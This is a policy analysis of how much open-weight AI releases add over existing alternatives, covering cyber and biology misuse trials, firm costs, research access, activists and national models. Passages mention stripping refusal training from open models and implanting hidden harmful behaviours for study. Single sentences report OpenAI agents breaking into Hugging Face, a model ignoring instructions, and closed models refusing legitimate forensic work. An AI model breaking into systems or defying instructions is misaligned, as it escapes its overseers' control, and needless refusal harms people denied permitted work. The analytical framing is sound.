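If Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3, small groups would probably have waited about ten more weeks for an equally capable open model, until Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. This assumes that no other open model reached the same level sooner. Early results suggested that Kimi K3.1 Pro might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. All six Firefox versions in Epoch AI's experiment came out during those ten weeks. For a group without access to a strong closed model, GLM-5.3's release could have made it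 possible to attack them.

Ten weeks would also have helped maintainers, but only if they had heard about the flaws and had time to fix them. A longer delay would have required Moonshot and the other open developers to hold back too. Saxe doubts this could happen, because it would need more cooperation between the United States and China than they have managed on Taiwan, Iran or climate change.

A column in Lawfare argues that governments should do more to secure government and private systems, to prepare for a world where everyone can run a Mythos-level model on a desktop computer. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, examines the growing risk from hostile non-state groups that obtain open AI, and why policy hasn't kept up. Better security would help against those groups whichever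 model they used, but small projects that can't do the work themselves would need someone to pay for it.

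## Individuals and small groups in biology

A model can explain laboratory work in biology, but a person still has to get the materials, handle them correctly and repeat the steps that fail, often for weeks. Cyberattacks are carried out on computers, so a model that writes the code can also run it, read the error messages and try again.

Absorption is therefore difficult in biology. The work requires information, but also laboratory skill, materials and time, which a model supplies only in part. A model can look at a photograph and suggest why an experiment failed, which replaces some of a supervisor's help. But laboratory skill includes tacit knowledge, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, which people pick up through practice and find hard to put into words.

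### Two trials with novices

Two trials published in February 2026 measured how much AI models help novices, and their results look contradictory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a laboratory, while *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested them on problems they solved on a computer. The team behind the second trial came from the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and two universities.

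| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 people with little laboratory experience | 57 biology novices, 47 of them with a science or engineering background |
| Time | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks |
| Models | The best from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 | Mainly o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 |
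| Comparison | The web without AI | The web without AI |
| Tasks | Five basic laboratory tasks, three of which formed the core set | Eight sets of written questions and design problems |
| Main result | 5.2% finished the core set with models, 6.6% without | About 17% accuracy with models, about 5% without |
| Effect (95% interval) | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

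A ratio of 1 would mean that the models made no difference. The interval in the laboratory trial runs from success being about a quarter as likely with a model to 2.6 times as likely, so that result alone rules out very little. Only nine people finished the core set, four with models and five without. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the rates they observed, the trial had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

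Others had also expected more. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people beforehand, including specialists in biosecurity and virology, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. From this survey, Hong and colleagues cite forecasts of 27% with models and 12% without.

The more detailed measures were more favourable to the models. In the task of growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 monitored laboratory steps, more people completed the step with models than without. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks, in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site,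 the non-profit that ran the trial, similarly interprets the result as some evidence against a large effect, along with signs of modest help.

The computer-based trial found a clear effect, but "four times" slightly overstates it. The 4.16 figure is an odds ratio, and the percentage of correct answers rose by a factor of about three and a half. Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. They also beat experts who had only the web on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this comparison may overstate the novices' advantage.

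Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% alone, while novices using them scored 25.3%. By this rough measure of absorption, the novices achieved about half of what the models could do on the test, even though the work was entirely on a screen.

### How both results can be true

Part of the difference comes from what counted as success. Participants in the computer-based trial could submit the model's answer, but those in the laboratory trial still had to do physical work after getting one. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two trials and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

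The next-best alternative to AI was also better in the laboratory. Both groups there named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show someone how to hold an instrument, and a written explanation adds little, but few videos would help a novice with an obscure virology question.

One set of tasks in the computer-based trial also supports this. Everyone who attempted it received the key research paper at the start, and people with models scored 53.4% while people without them scored 58.2%, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed the part of the work that models would have made easier. The evidence is fairly weak because the organisers accidentally left out some of the instructions for these tasks and some models refused to help.

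Chance may also explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the two ranges barely overlap. The low end of the computer-based estimate is about 2.4 times when converted from odds to percentages, and the high end of the laboratory estimate is 2.62 times.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the laboratory participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, which novices often can't recognize. A lack of tacit knowledge that the models couldn't supply may therefore not fully explain the novices' results. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models lost some faith in them, while participants without models became more convinced that a model would have helped.

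How long this result will last depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked manual skill, a better model would change little. If the advice was wrong, the problem was partly R, the model's capability, which developers are improving quickly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November, introduced a test of 100 routine problems in reading raw laboratory data, and GPT-6 Astra did better on it than an earlier OpenAI model. No novices took part, so the test shows a rise in R but not how much of it a beginner could use.

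Some biologists think tacit knowledge was never much of a barrier. Jia, Bostock and Mak wrote *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* with colleagues at SecureBio who have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only foundational skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on other people's inexperience. The laboratory trial gives this view some support, because more than half of the novices without AI grew cells, a task the organisers had expected to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor. But the low completion rate for the core set of tasks suggests that completing a series of them is much harder than completing any one.

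The trial was also easier for its participants than the same work would be for most individuals at home, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to join the tasks into one continuous project. However, they could work only four hours a day for eight weeks, and a determined person could continue for longer.

People who lack laboratory skills can also use somebody else's laboratory. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a written request into an experiment. Like the farmer's cassava app, it lets users rely on other people's skill. Those people still had to build the laboratory, stock it and fix some equipment failures, and they can refuse a request. Turner points out that the research behind AutoDNA doesn't measure how much a novice would gain from using it.

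### Do trained people gain more?

A trained biologist can ask better questions than a novice and notice bad answers, which raises absorption. But the biologist also has a higher B, and the formula doesn't determine which effect is larger.

Anthropic ran a small trial with PhD-level biologists before it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Participants had 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult laboratory procedure that was already in the scientific literature. Graders checked each plan for 18 possible errors, any one of which would have made the procedure fail. The twelve people using a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards made 4.3 errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the ten using the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people who had only the web.

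The model helped, but nobody wrote a complete plan, and all but two people made at least four fatal errors. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 errors in five attempts without a human partner, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. The biologists clearly didn't add much, though five attempts are too few to show that they added nothing. The results are also noisy. In an earlier trial, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the group using its successor, though they had four days to complete their 16 hours of work and the later groups had three.

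Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to work with Mythos Preview and rate how much it helped. The median rating was 2 out of 4, which meant that it saved an expert meaningful time. Several separately said that it helped most with subjects the user knew least about. One warned that this could be an illusion, because people are worse at spotting mistakes outside their own field.

If the remark is right, the person who gains most may be a trained biologist working just outside their speciality. A graduate student moving into a new area already has laboratory skills and a place to work, and mainly lacks the knowledge that a model supplies best, whereas a complete novice lacks nearly everything and a specialist lacks very little. This fits the pattern in which actors in the middle gain most, but nobody seems to have tested it by giving novices, students and specialists the same laboratory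 task and the same model. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed AI's effect on the task of growing cells, but all their participants had little experience.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published reflections by a researcher who helped run the laboratory trial. The researcher calls for work on expert trials to begin now, because expert teams are harder to recruit than novices and success in original research is harder to define.

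All the models in these trials are now out of date. The novices used models from mid-2025, and the biologists used one from April 2026. Its successor, Mythos 5, followed in June. Anthropic wrote that a version of Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced people who wanted to cause harm, and that this was harder to judge than for earlier models.

Honest researchers benefit from the same abilities. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes models that help both experts and non-experts with the computational part of designing proteins, which used to take specialists days or weeks. Testing the designs in a laboratory still takes weeks, so a small group with a good model may finish its planning much sooner but wait as long as other groups for results.

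### From model uplift to release uplift

These trials measure model uplift, the difference between what people can do with an AI model and what they can do with the web alone. Release uplift is the counterfactual uplift of a particular release, so its baseline also includes older open models and closed models with their safeguards on.

That baseline depends on whether a closed developer would accept the person as a customer. Suppose a novice scores 10 points on a biology task with the web alone, 16 with the best older open model, 18 with a closed model and 20 with a new open model (all invented figures). The release uplift is 2 points for someone who can use the closed model and 4 for someone its developer would turn away. A trial that compared the new model only with the web would show an uplift of 10.

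Only the release uplift matters in deciding whether to publish the weights, and it has probably changed a good deal since 2025 for reasons unrelated to open models. In the computer-based trial, 89.6% of the participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. At that time, a closed model was nearly as useful to a malicious novice as one without safeguards, so an equally capable open model would have added little.

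Closed developers have since become stricter about biology. According to R&D World, if the system flags a biological research request from an ordinary user of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, it passes the request to a weaker model, while selected American organisations can apply by invitation for fuller access. The better such safeguards work, the lower B is for the people they are meant to stop, and the more those people would gain from an open model without safeguards, which makes the decision to release one matter more.

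The same safeguards also lower B for honest people who trigger them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports an update that cut biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%, mainly to stop the system from flagging everyday questions about health and education. A doctor who wants to understand a test result now has less need of an open model, but a graduate student abroad who works on a sensitive but legitimate topic at a university without special access may still need one.

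Older open models have also improved. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that 13 open models scored between 48.3% and 61% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. The closed models in the computer-based trial had averaged 41.1% on an earlier version of that test. Anyone can now download models that are probably better at biology than those used in either novice trial. The trials therefore give some indication of the lowest level of help available to the public today, but not of what the next release would add.

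### What a trial of a release would look like

The simplest trial for measuring a release's uplift compares two groups. One can use everything available the day before the release, including the web, older open models with their refusals removed, and the public versions of closed models. The other can also use the new model, with its refusals removed and some fine-tuning, since capable actors would do both. The difference in performance between the groups is the release's uplift for that kind of person. Researchers would need to run separate trials for novices and trained people, because averaging their results would hide how the uplift differs between them.

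Adding a separate group for each alternative would show where the gain came from. If people did equally well with an older open model and the new one, but worse with a safeguarded closed model, the new release would have changed little, because the older open model had already provided most of the gain.

Hong and colleagues used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous work, as any responsible laboratory trial would. But the closed model's safeguards may allow a harmless request where they would block a dangerous one, so the trial could overstate how useful the model is to an attacker. Researchers could partly correct for this by separately measuring how often the safeguards stop dangerous requests.

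Sample size is a bigger obstacle. A new release usually improves only slightly on existing models, and detecting a small difference takes a large trial. Suppose a release raised the share of novices who finish a set of laboratory tasks from 7% to 9% (invented figures). To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance threshold, researchers would need about 2,900 people in each group. Hong and colleagues had 76 people in one group and 77 in the other. Measuring how far each person got, instead of only whether they finished, would reduce the number needed, but probably not enough for a developer to run such a trial before each release.

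### The nearest thing to one

Reflection AI, an American developer, came closest with Beam, its first open-weight model. It recruited 20 people with no scientific education and gave ten of them Beam and the other ten Kimi K3, which was already public. They had five hours to write a plan for a dangerous laboratory task, using only their assigned model. They did no laboratory work, and a specialist graded the plans.

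The group with Beam averaged 0.4 points and the group with Kimi K3 averaged 6.6, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nearly all of it came from one person in the Kimi K3 group who scored 56. Without that person, the group would have averaged about 1.1. Seventeen of the 20 people scored zero, and the median in both groups was zero.

Reflection AI compared its model with an existing open model, which is the right kind of baseline, and in that respect its trial is more useful for a release decision than the two larger ones. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss also compared it with existing open models, but without human participants. Reflection AI's trial can't show much, though, because almost everyone scored zero, so the task was too hard to reveal whether one model was better than the other. The trial also had no group using a closed model or the web alone, so it gives little support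 to Reflection AI's broader conclusion that neither model offers novices material help.

Beam's low score may also partly reflect its training to refuse dangerous requests. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, more than all but one of the other 12 open models, and Reflection AI describes no attempt to remove those refusals for the trial. A skilled user could undo the refusal training and share the modified model with novices.

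Even so, this is more than most open developers have published. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, and none for DeepSeek, Meta or Z.ai. Reflection AI says it has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models.

METR proposes that researchers run large trials about twice a year, testing several models together, and use the results to check the quicker tests that developers run before each release. If a trial found a danger that the quicker tests had missed, the developer could tighten its safeguards. METR notes that this works only for releases that can be reversed. A developer releasing open weights would need the results before publishing, but the laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million.

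But most of that cost was fixed, and METR says that adding another model is fairly easy once participants have been recruited. The next large trial could include the best existing open model as well as the web, so that the developer of a later open model would at least have a recent baseline.

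## Firms, researchers and civic groups without frontier compute

A software company, a university laboratory or a human rights group can't train a frontier model, but most can rent one. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). For most purposes it is better than any model they could download, so they usually gain no raw capability from an open release.

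An open release can still make these groups' work cheaper and give them more control over it. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) names savings, customisation and independence from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI as the attractions of Amazon's Ergo. Some users do gain capability, because their work requires the weights or because closed services are unavailable to them or refuse to serve them.

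### What a finished task costs

Amazon (2026) tested Ergo on coding tasks from its own businesses, which it had kept out of the training data. Ergo passed 65.4% of them at an average cost of $1.41 per task, and Opus 5.5 passed 85.3%. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Amazon put Ergo's cost at a tenth of Opus 5.5's, so Opus 5.5 would have cost about $14.10 per task. Dividing each model's cost by its pass rate gives $2.16 per solved task for Ergo and about $16.53 for Opus 5.5.

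Ergo accounts for only part of that saving. On the same test, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed 58.6% of tasks at $1.58 per task, or $2.70 per solved task. A firm willing to use a Chinese model could have had most of the saving from Kimi a month earlier, and Ergo saves it a further 54 cents. A firm that had ruled out Chinese models probably gains more from Ergo.

These figures leave out the people involved. The Rundown AI advises firms to compare the cost of an accepted result, including retries and human review. Suppose that an engineer does by hand whatever the model fails to do. The average cost of a task is then

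C = m + (1 − p) × h

where m is the cost of the model's attempt, p is its pass rate and h is the cost of doing the task by hand. The table uses invented values of h. Its last column assumes that automatic tests catch Ergo's failures and pass them to Opus 5.5.

| Cost of doing the task by hand (invented) | Ergo only | Opus 5.5 only | Ergo first, then Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $8.33 | $17.04 | $9.23 |
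| $64 | $23.55 | $23.51 | $15.70 |
| $200 | $70.61 | $43.50 | $35.69 |

Ergo alone is cheaper than Opus 5.5 only if the manual work costs less than about $64, which is 48 minutes of an engineer's time at $80 an hour (also an invented figure). Using both is better than using Opus 5.5 for everything, but only where tests can reliably show whether an attempt worked. If nobody notices a failure until it reaches customers, h could be very large.

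The tenfold price difference may not hold for other work. At list prices, Ergo's tokens cost between about a seventh and a quarter as much as Opus 5.5's, so the rest of the difference presumably came from Ergo using fewer tokens on Amazon's tasks. *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, by the software developer Adam Bien, describes a single comparison using an agent that turns a podcast transcript into titles, links and a summary. Ergo instead used 23% more output tokens than Opus 5.5 on that task, and the run cost between $0.21 and $0.35, compared with $1.04 for Opus 5.5.

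Ergo also returned fewer verified links than Opus 5.5 (20 compared with 32), and it included a personal topic about the guest that Opus 5.5 had asked about first. Bien thought Opus 5.5 was worth the extra money for this job. One run is weak evidence, but if Opus 5.5 cost only three to five times as much on Amazon's tasks too, the $64 threshold would fall to between $14 and $28.

Ergo is the wrong choice for very long jobs. On Amazon's hardest set of these, it passed 20.5% and Opus 5.5 passed 60.1%. About four in five attempts with Ergo would fail, and an engineer might need hours to find out which ones. This gap doesn't appear on every public benchmark. On DeepSWE, Ergo scored 74.2 and Opus 5.5 scored 71.3, so it's safer for a firm to try both models on its own work.

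### What control is worth

Most firms that choose Ergo will probably rent it from a host. Its 1.1 trillion parameters would take up 550 gigabytes at half a byte each, which just fits on eight H100s. Those GPUs would cost about $11,700 a month at the rate of $2 per GPU-hour quoted earlier, and the same money would buy about 8,300 coding tasks at Amazon's $1.41 each. A firm with fewer tasks than that would spend more by running the model itself, even without counting the cost of staff to maintain the server.

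Competition between hosts usually keeps the price of open models low, but Amazon has kept some control over who can host Ergo. According to The Rundown AI, a company needs a separate agreement with Amazon to offer Ergo as a service if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months.

Firms that pay extra to run a model themselves often do so for privacy. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told the trade publication IT Brew that open models most interest businesses in heavily regulated industries, such as finance and healthcare, where keeping data in-house is important, and businesses that have a working product with many users and want to cut its running costs. A hospital that can't send records to an outside company has no closed alternative for that work, so an open model gives it capability as well as privacy. Many hospitals are less constrained. Mozilla, which promotes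 open models, acknowledges that closed services include common security and health-privacy assurances as standard.

An open model also protects a firm against losing its supplier. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) compares using a closed model to renting and using an open one to owning, and warns that a price change or outage at a few laboratories would spread to every business that depends on them. Its author, Hrant Kostanyan, works for Reflection AI, which would benefit if more firms agreed. The point about dependence is still sound, but a firm that uses an open model through a host depends on that host, although it can switch to another.

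Earlier open-weight releases already provide most of the protection that a new one would offer against losing access to a closed model. A firm with a copy of K3.1 Pro has a fallback if Anthropic closes its account. Ergo would improve that fallback only where it performs better than K3.1 Pro, or if the United States restricted Chinese AI companies, which The Rundown AI mentions as a possibility. Any fallback may also be of little use if nobody has tested it before it is needed.

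An open model can give a firm new capability even when stronger closed models are available, if those models refuse the task. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's responders tried to reconstruct the attack with leading closed models. According to the World Economic Forum, the models refused because their safeguards treated the forensic work as hacking, so Hugging Face used the weaker, open GLM-5.2 instead.

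### Who uses open models, and what they save

Ramp, an expense platform, tracks AI spending by the American businesses that use it. Its *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that 5.8% of businesses with any AI spending in June 2026 paid for a platform that offers many models, up from 4.5% in January. Of these, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, so they were mostly adding open models to closed ones. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* later put the share at 6.4% of businesses with AI spending, or 3.6% of all businesses. The platforms offer closed models too, so these figures probably overstate adoption of open models, though they may miss firms that run models on their own machines.

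Open models look much more popular when measured by tokens than by customers or money. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) measured open models' share on OpenRouter. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* and *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) give figures from Vercel, which runs a similar gateway for developers. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) covers customers of the data company Databricks. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed companies for *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*.

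| Source | Where | When | Open share of tokens or usage | Open share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | OpenRouter | 2025 | About 20% | Under 5% |
| Constellation Research | Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| Kitson | Vercel | August 2026 | 56% | – |
| Blake | Databricks | July to November 2026 | 7.3%, rising to 30.9% | – |
| Menlo Ventures | Companies generally | 2026 | 19% | 4% |

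The sources cover different customers, which probably explains much of the spread. Databricks draws its data from thousands of large organisations, while Vercel and OpenRouter attract developers who want to switch between models. Open models have a substantial or growing share in all five sources, but they bring in very little money in the three that report spending. Low prices would produce that pattern even if open and closed models did equally useful work. It would also appear if firms used open models for bulk work and closed ones for tasks where mistakes are expensive.

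Nagle and Yue found that closed models cost on average six times as much as open ones, yet many customers chose a closed model when a cheaper open one scored higher on benchmarks. They estimated that all those customers together would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching. They also calculated the effect of moving existing users of open models to closed ones, which gave a value of between $350 million and $1.23 billion. This range is much closer to the uplift that open models actually provided.

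The larger figure is an upper limit on what better choices could have achieved. Nagle, who is also chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, told Eastwood that it leaves out the cost of switching (*AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*). Benchmarks also miss reliability and many other things customers pay for. The smaller figure leaves out fine-tuning and whatever researchers learned from the models.

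Firms that don't use open models may still gain from a release if it forces closed developers to cut prices. Ramp's index of the average price per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 after OpenAI and Anthropic announced cuts. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports a further 21% fall in a month and expects new entrants to speed up the decline. These figures don't separate the effect of open models from that of competition between closed developers, and frontier models still accounted for 69.5% of spending in October. But if open releases caused even a small part of the fall, that part could be worth more to firms than the direct savings from using open models.

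### Whether skilled firms gain more

Trials of AI assistance have had mixed results on whether strong or weak performers gain more. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The agents resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. Novice and low-skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced barely changed. The other agents seem to have picked up the best agents' habits through the assistant.

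Otis and colleagues found the opposite in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, a randomised trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. An AI adviser made no difference on average. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by 15% to 20%, depending on the version of the paper, while those with weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse, apparently because they asked about harder problems.

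Adopting an open model is more like a business owner having to decide which advice to follow than a support agent getting a suggested reply to a familiar question. Someone has to choose a model, find a host or set up a server, and check that the results are good enough. Both trials used closed models that other people had set up, so they don't measure this work.

Adoption data suggest that the ability to run and maintain a model matters. Businesses on Ramp's multi-model platforms spent a median of $248 per employee on AI in June, about 23 times as much as the median business with any AI spending. In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The developers complained most about infrastructure costs, security and maintenance, and only 17% said the models weren't good enough.

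The size of the firm also matters. Suppose that switching to Ergo costs $50,000 in staff time (an invented figure). If each solved task saves $14.37, ignoring the cost of failures, a firm needs about 3,500 tasks to recover the money. That would take under two months at 2,000 tasks a month, but more than 14 years at 20 a month. The small firm would do better to wait for a software supplier to make the switch and lower its prices.

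### Researchers who need the weights

A closed model's API returns text, but a researcher studying why the model produced that text needs its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. With the weights, the researcher can record these activations while the model processes true and false statements. A simple classifier may then learn to tell the two sets apart, which could be a step towards detecting when a model gives an answer that conflicts with its own information. To check that the pattern isn't a coincidence, the researcher can change the activations while the model is running and see whether its answers change.

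Other safety research involves changing the weights. A team might train a hidden harmful behavior into a model and test whether ordinary safety training removes it. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) calls for the United States to develop safeguards that users can't easily remove from open models. Researchers need the weights to test such a safeguard, because they have to try to remove it.

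Without a new open model, most researchers would use an older one. That may be nearly as good for studying how language models in general represent true and false statements, so the new release adds little. It adds more when a behaviour appears only in capable models. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 kept reproducing memorised code against instructions, and other researchers can download the model to look for the cause, which they couldn't do with a model too weak to attempt the task.

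Hardware limits researchers more than it limits firms. Companies that host open-weight models generally return only text, as closed services do, so a researcher who wants the activations has to control the machine that runs the model. A university group with four GPUs can't run Kimi K3 or Ergo itself, and may gain more from a good model with 30 billion parameters. Researchers also lack the training data, so they often can't trace where a behaviour came from.

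Some researchers can also get special access to a closed model or join the company that makes it. AISI and CAISI have tested closed models with the safeguards off, so Kostanyan goes too far in writing that closed laboratories ask the public to take their safety claims on faith. But few outsiders get that kind of access, and the developer decides who does. Publishing Ergo's weights helps people check Anthropic's claims about Claude only if what researchers learn from Ergo also applies to Claude.

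### Activists under authoritarian governments

Gladstein (2026) argues in the *Journal of Democracy* article *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* that these models are critical for activists. Gladstein has spent two years helping the Human Rights Foundation train civil liberties groups to use AI and describes these groups as full of ideas but short of staff. Activists have used AI agents to build online museums about political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when the internet goes down.

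These examples show that AI is useful to activists, but not how much of the work needed open weights. Gladstein's argument for open weights is mainly about privacy. Anthropic and OpenAI can read what users send them, governments can demand it, and spies or rogue employees can steal it. An activist who runs a model on a laptop avoids all three risks. Closed services also generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people, many of them under authoritarian rule.

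An activist's alternative to a new open model depends on the task. A closed model may be safe for translating a public statement, in which case an open one adds nothing. The same closed model could be too dangerous to use with a list of people who will be at tomorrow's protest. The activist would then have to use an older open model or do the work by hand, so a better open model could help a lot. The danger also varies by country, because a government may struggle to get records from American companies that don't deal with it, but has more influence over companies that want to stay in its market.

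A local model doesn't protect a dissident whose laptop the police have seized or infected with spyware, so Gladstein's claim that open weights are "the only way" for dissidents to use AI without leaking information is too strong. A government can also block the sites that distribute models, although people can pass copies around by hand.

Putting a released model to use is the bigger problem. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone can't run the agents that activists need, and that local AI is still at an early stage. An activist could rent a larger open model from a host abroad, but the host can read the requests and will probably want payment. A release like K3.1 Pro therefore does little at first for someone with only a laptop.

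The best open models are also mostly Chinese, and may carry political biases built in by their developers. Fitz Nowlan of the software company SmartBear told IT Brew that this hardly matters for technical tasks like routing requests. It matters more to an activist writing about political prisoners in China. Reports that OpenAI found from a user linked to Chinese law enforcement suggest that the same privacy is available to the governments activists oppose.

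## States that cannot train a frontier model

Most governments can't train a frontier model but can pay for access to one, like the firms that choose between Ergo and Opus 5.5. Unlike a firm, a government also has to consider whether another government will cut off that access. Japan can buy closed American services, Iran mostly can't, and many states can buy them today but worry about losing them.

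### What each state would otherwise have

Under the formula U = max(0, a × R − B), the same release gives these states different amounts of uplift. The table reuses figures from the earlier invented example: 60 for the new open model, 45 for the best older open model and 70 for the best closed service.

| State (invented figures) | a | a × R | Next-best alternative | B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
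| Ally with closed services | 0.9 | 54 | Closed service | 63 | 0 |
| The same ally after losing them | 0.9 | 54 | Older open model | 40.5 | 13.5 |
| Sanctioned state | 0.7 | 42 | Older open model | 31.5 | 10.5 |

The sanctioned state can make less use of the release because it is short of chips. It therefore gains less than an ally that has just lost access to closed AI services, even though both would use the same older model without the release.

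A state that fears losing access is in the first row today and may move to the second. If it puts the chance of that at 20% (also an invented figure), its expected gain is 2.7 points. This understates the gain for a state whose tax office would stop working without the service, but may overstate it for a state that could download the weights after the cut-off. Such a state mainly needs servers and staff who have practised with an open model, and a release provides neither.

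The fear of losing access to US models has some basis. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The Harvard Law Review describes the order as a secret letter that arrived without warning. On 1 July, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) wrote in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that the government had already reversed its decision on Fable 5, but that the lost trust would be hard to repair.

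Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat both releases as responses to the ban. The announcements may have been timed in response, but building and testing such a model takes more than two days, so the work must have started earlier. In February, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, had already described many countries as hedging against the chance that the United States would restrict access. The June order also left other closed models available, so foreign customers lost less than the table's second row assumes.

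### National models built on foreign weights

CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries, excluding the United States and China. Most concern data centres and access to computing. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) examines the national model projects in an earlier version of CNAS's index. Of the 40 that disclosed their approach, 23 built at least partly on an existing open model and 17 trained only from scratch. Meta's Llama was the most common starting point, followed by French developer Mistral's models, Google's Gemma, and Qwen.

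Singapore's SEA-LION family includes versions built on Llama, Gemma and Qwen. For one version, the developers continued the general training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on another 200 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it on 12.3 million examples in English and 4.5 million in South-East Asian languages. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) puts the computing at 63,360 hours on H100 GPUs and 12,800 on newer H200s. At the $2 an hour quoted earlier for an H100, that comes to about $152,000, or somewhat more because H200s are more expensive.

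Switzerland trained from scratch its Apertus model, which has the same number of parameters. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the main run took about 6 million GPU-hours, nearly 80 times as many. At the same price per GPU-hour, that would cost about $12 million, which Singapore could easily afford. So Singapore probably gained less from the money it saved than from the research and data that Meta had already paid for to build Llama.

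Published compute totals for these projects also omit some of the computing used. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 53,000 H200 hours for a model designed for Indian languages, excluding tests, retries and discarded runs. Nearly half of those hours went to continued training on 974 billion tokens, and about a third went to fine-tuning.

Singapore gained a model that it can adapt to its region's languages and run on its own machines, though probably no general capability beyond what it could get by renting a closed model. Ukraine gave a similar reason, control over adaptation, for basing its national model on Gemma. In a report from the Tony Blair Institute, the Ukrainian contributor writes that "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box". A country at war also has good reasons to keep sensitive records off a foreign company's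 servers.

Companies in sanctioned countries do the same kind of work. *T-pro 2.0* (2025) describes how T-Tech, a Moscow company, adapted Qwen3 into a Russian reasoning model. T-Tech changed the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, so that Russian text needs fewer of them. It also added a small component that drafts text for the main model to check. Both changes make the model faster, which is especially useful where chips are hard to buy. T-Tech couldn't have made either change to a closed model it reached through an API.

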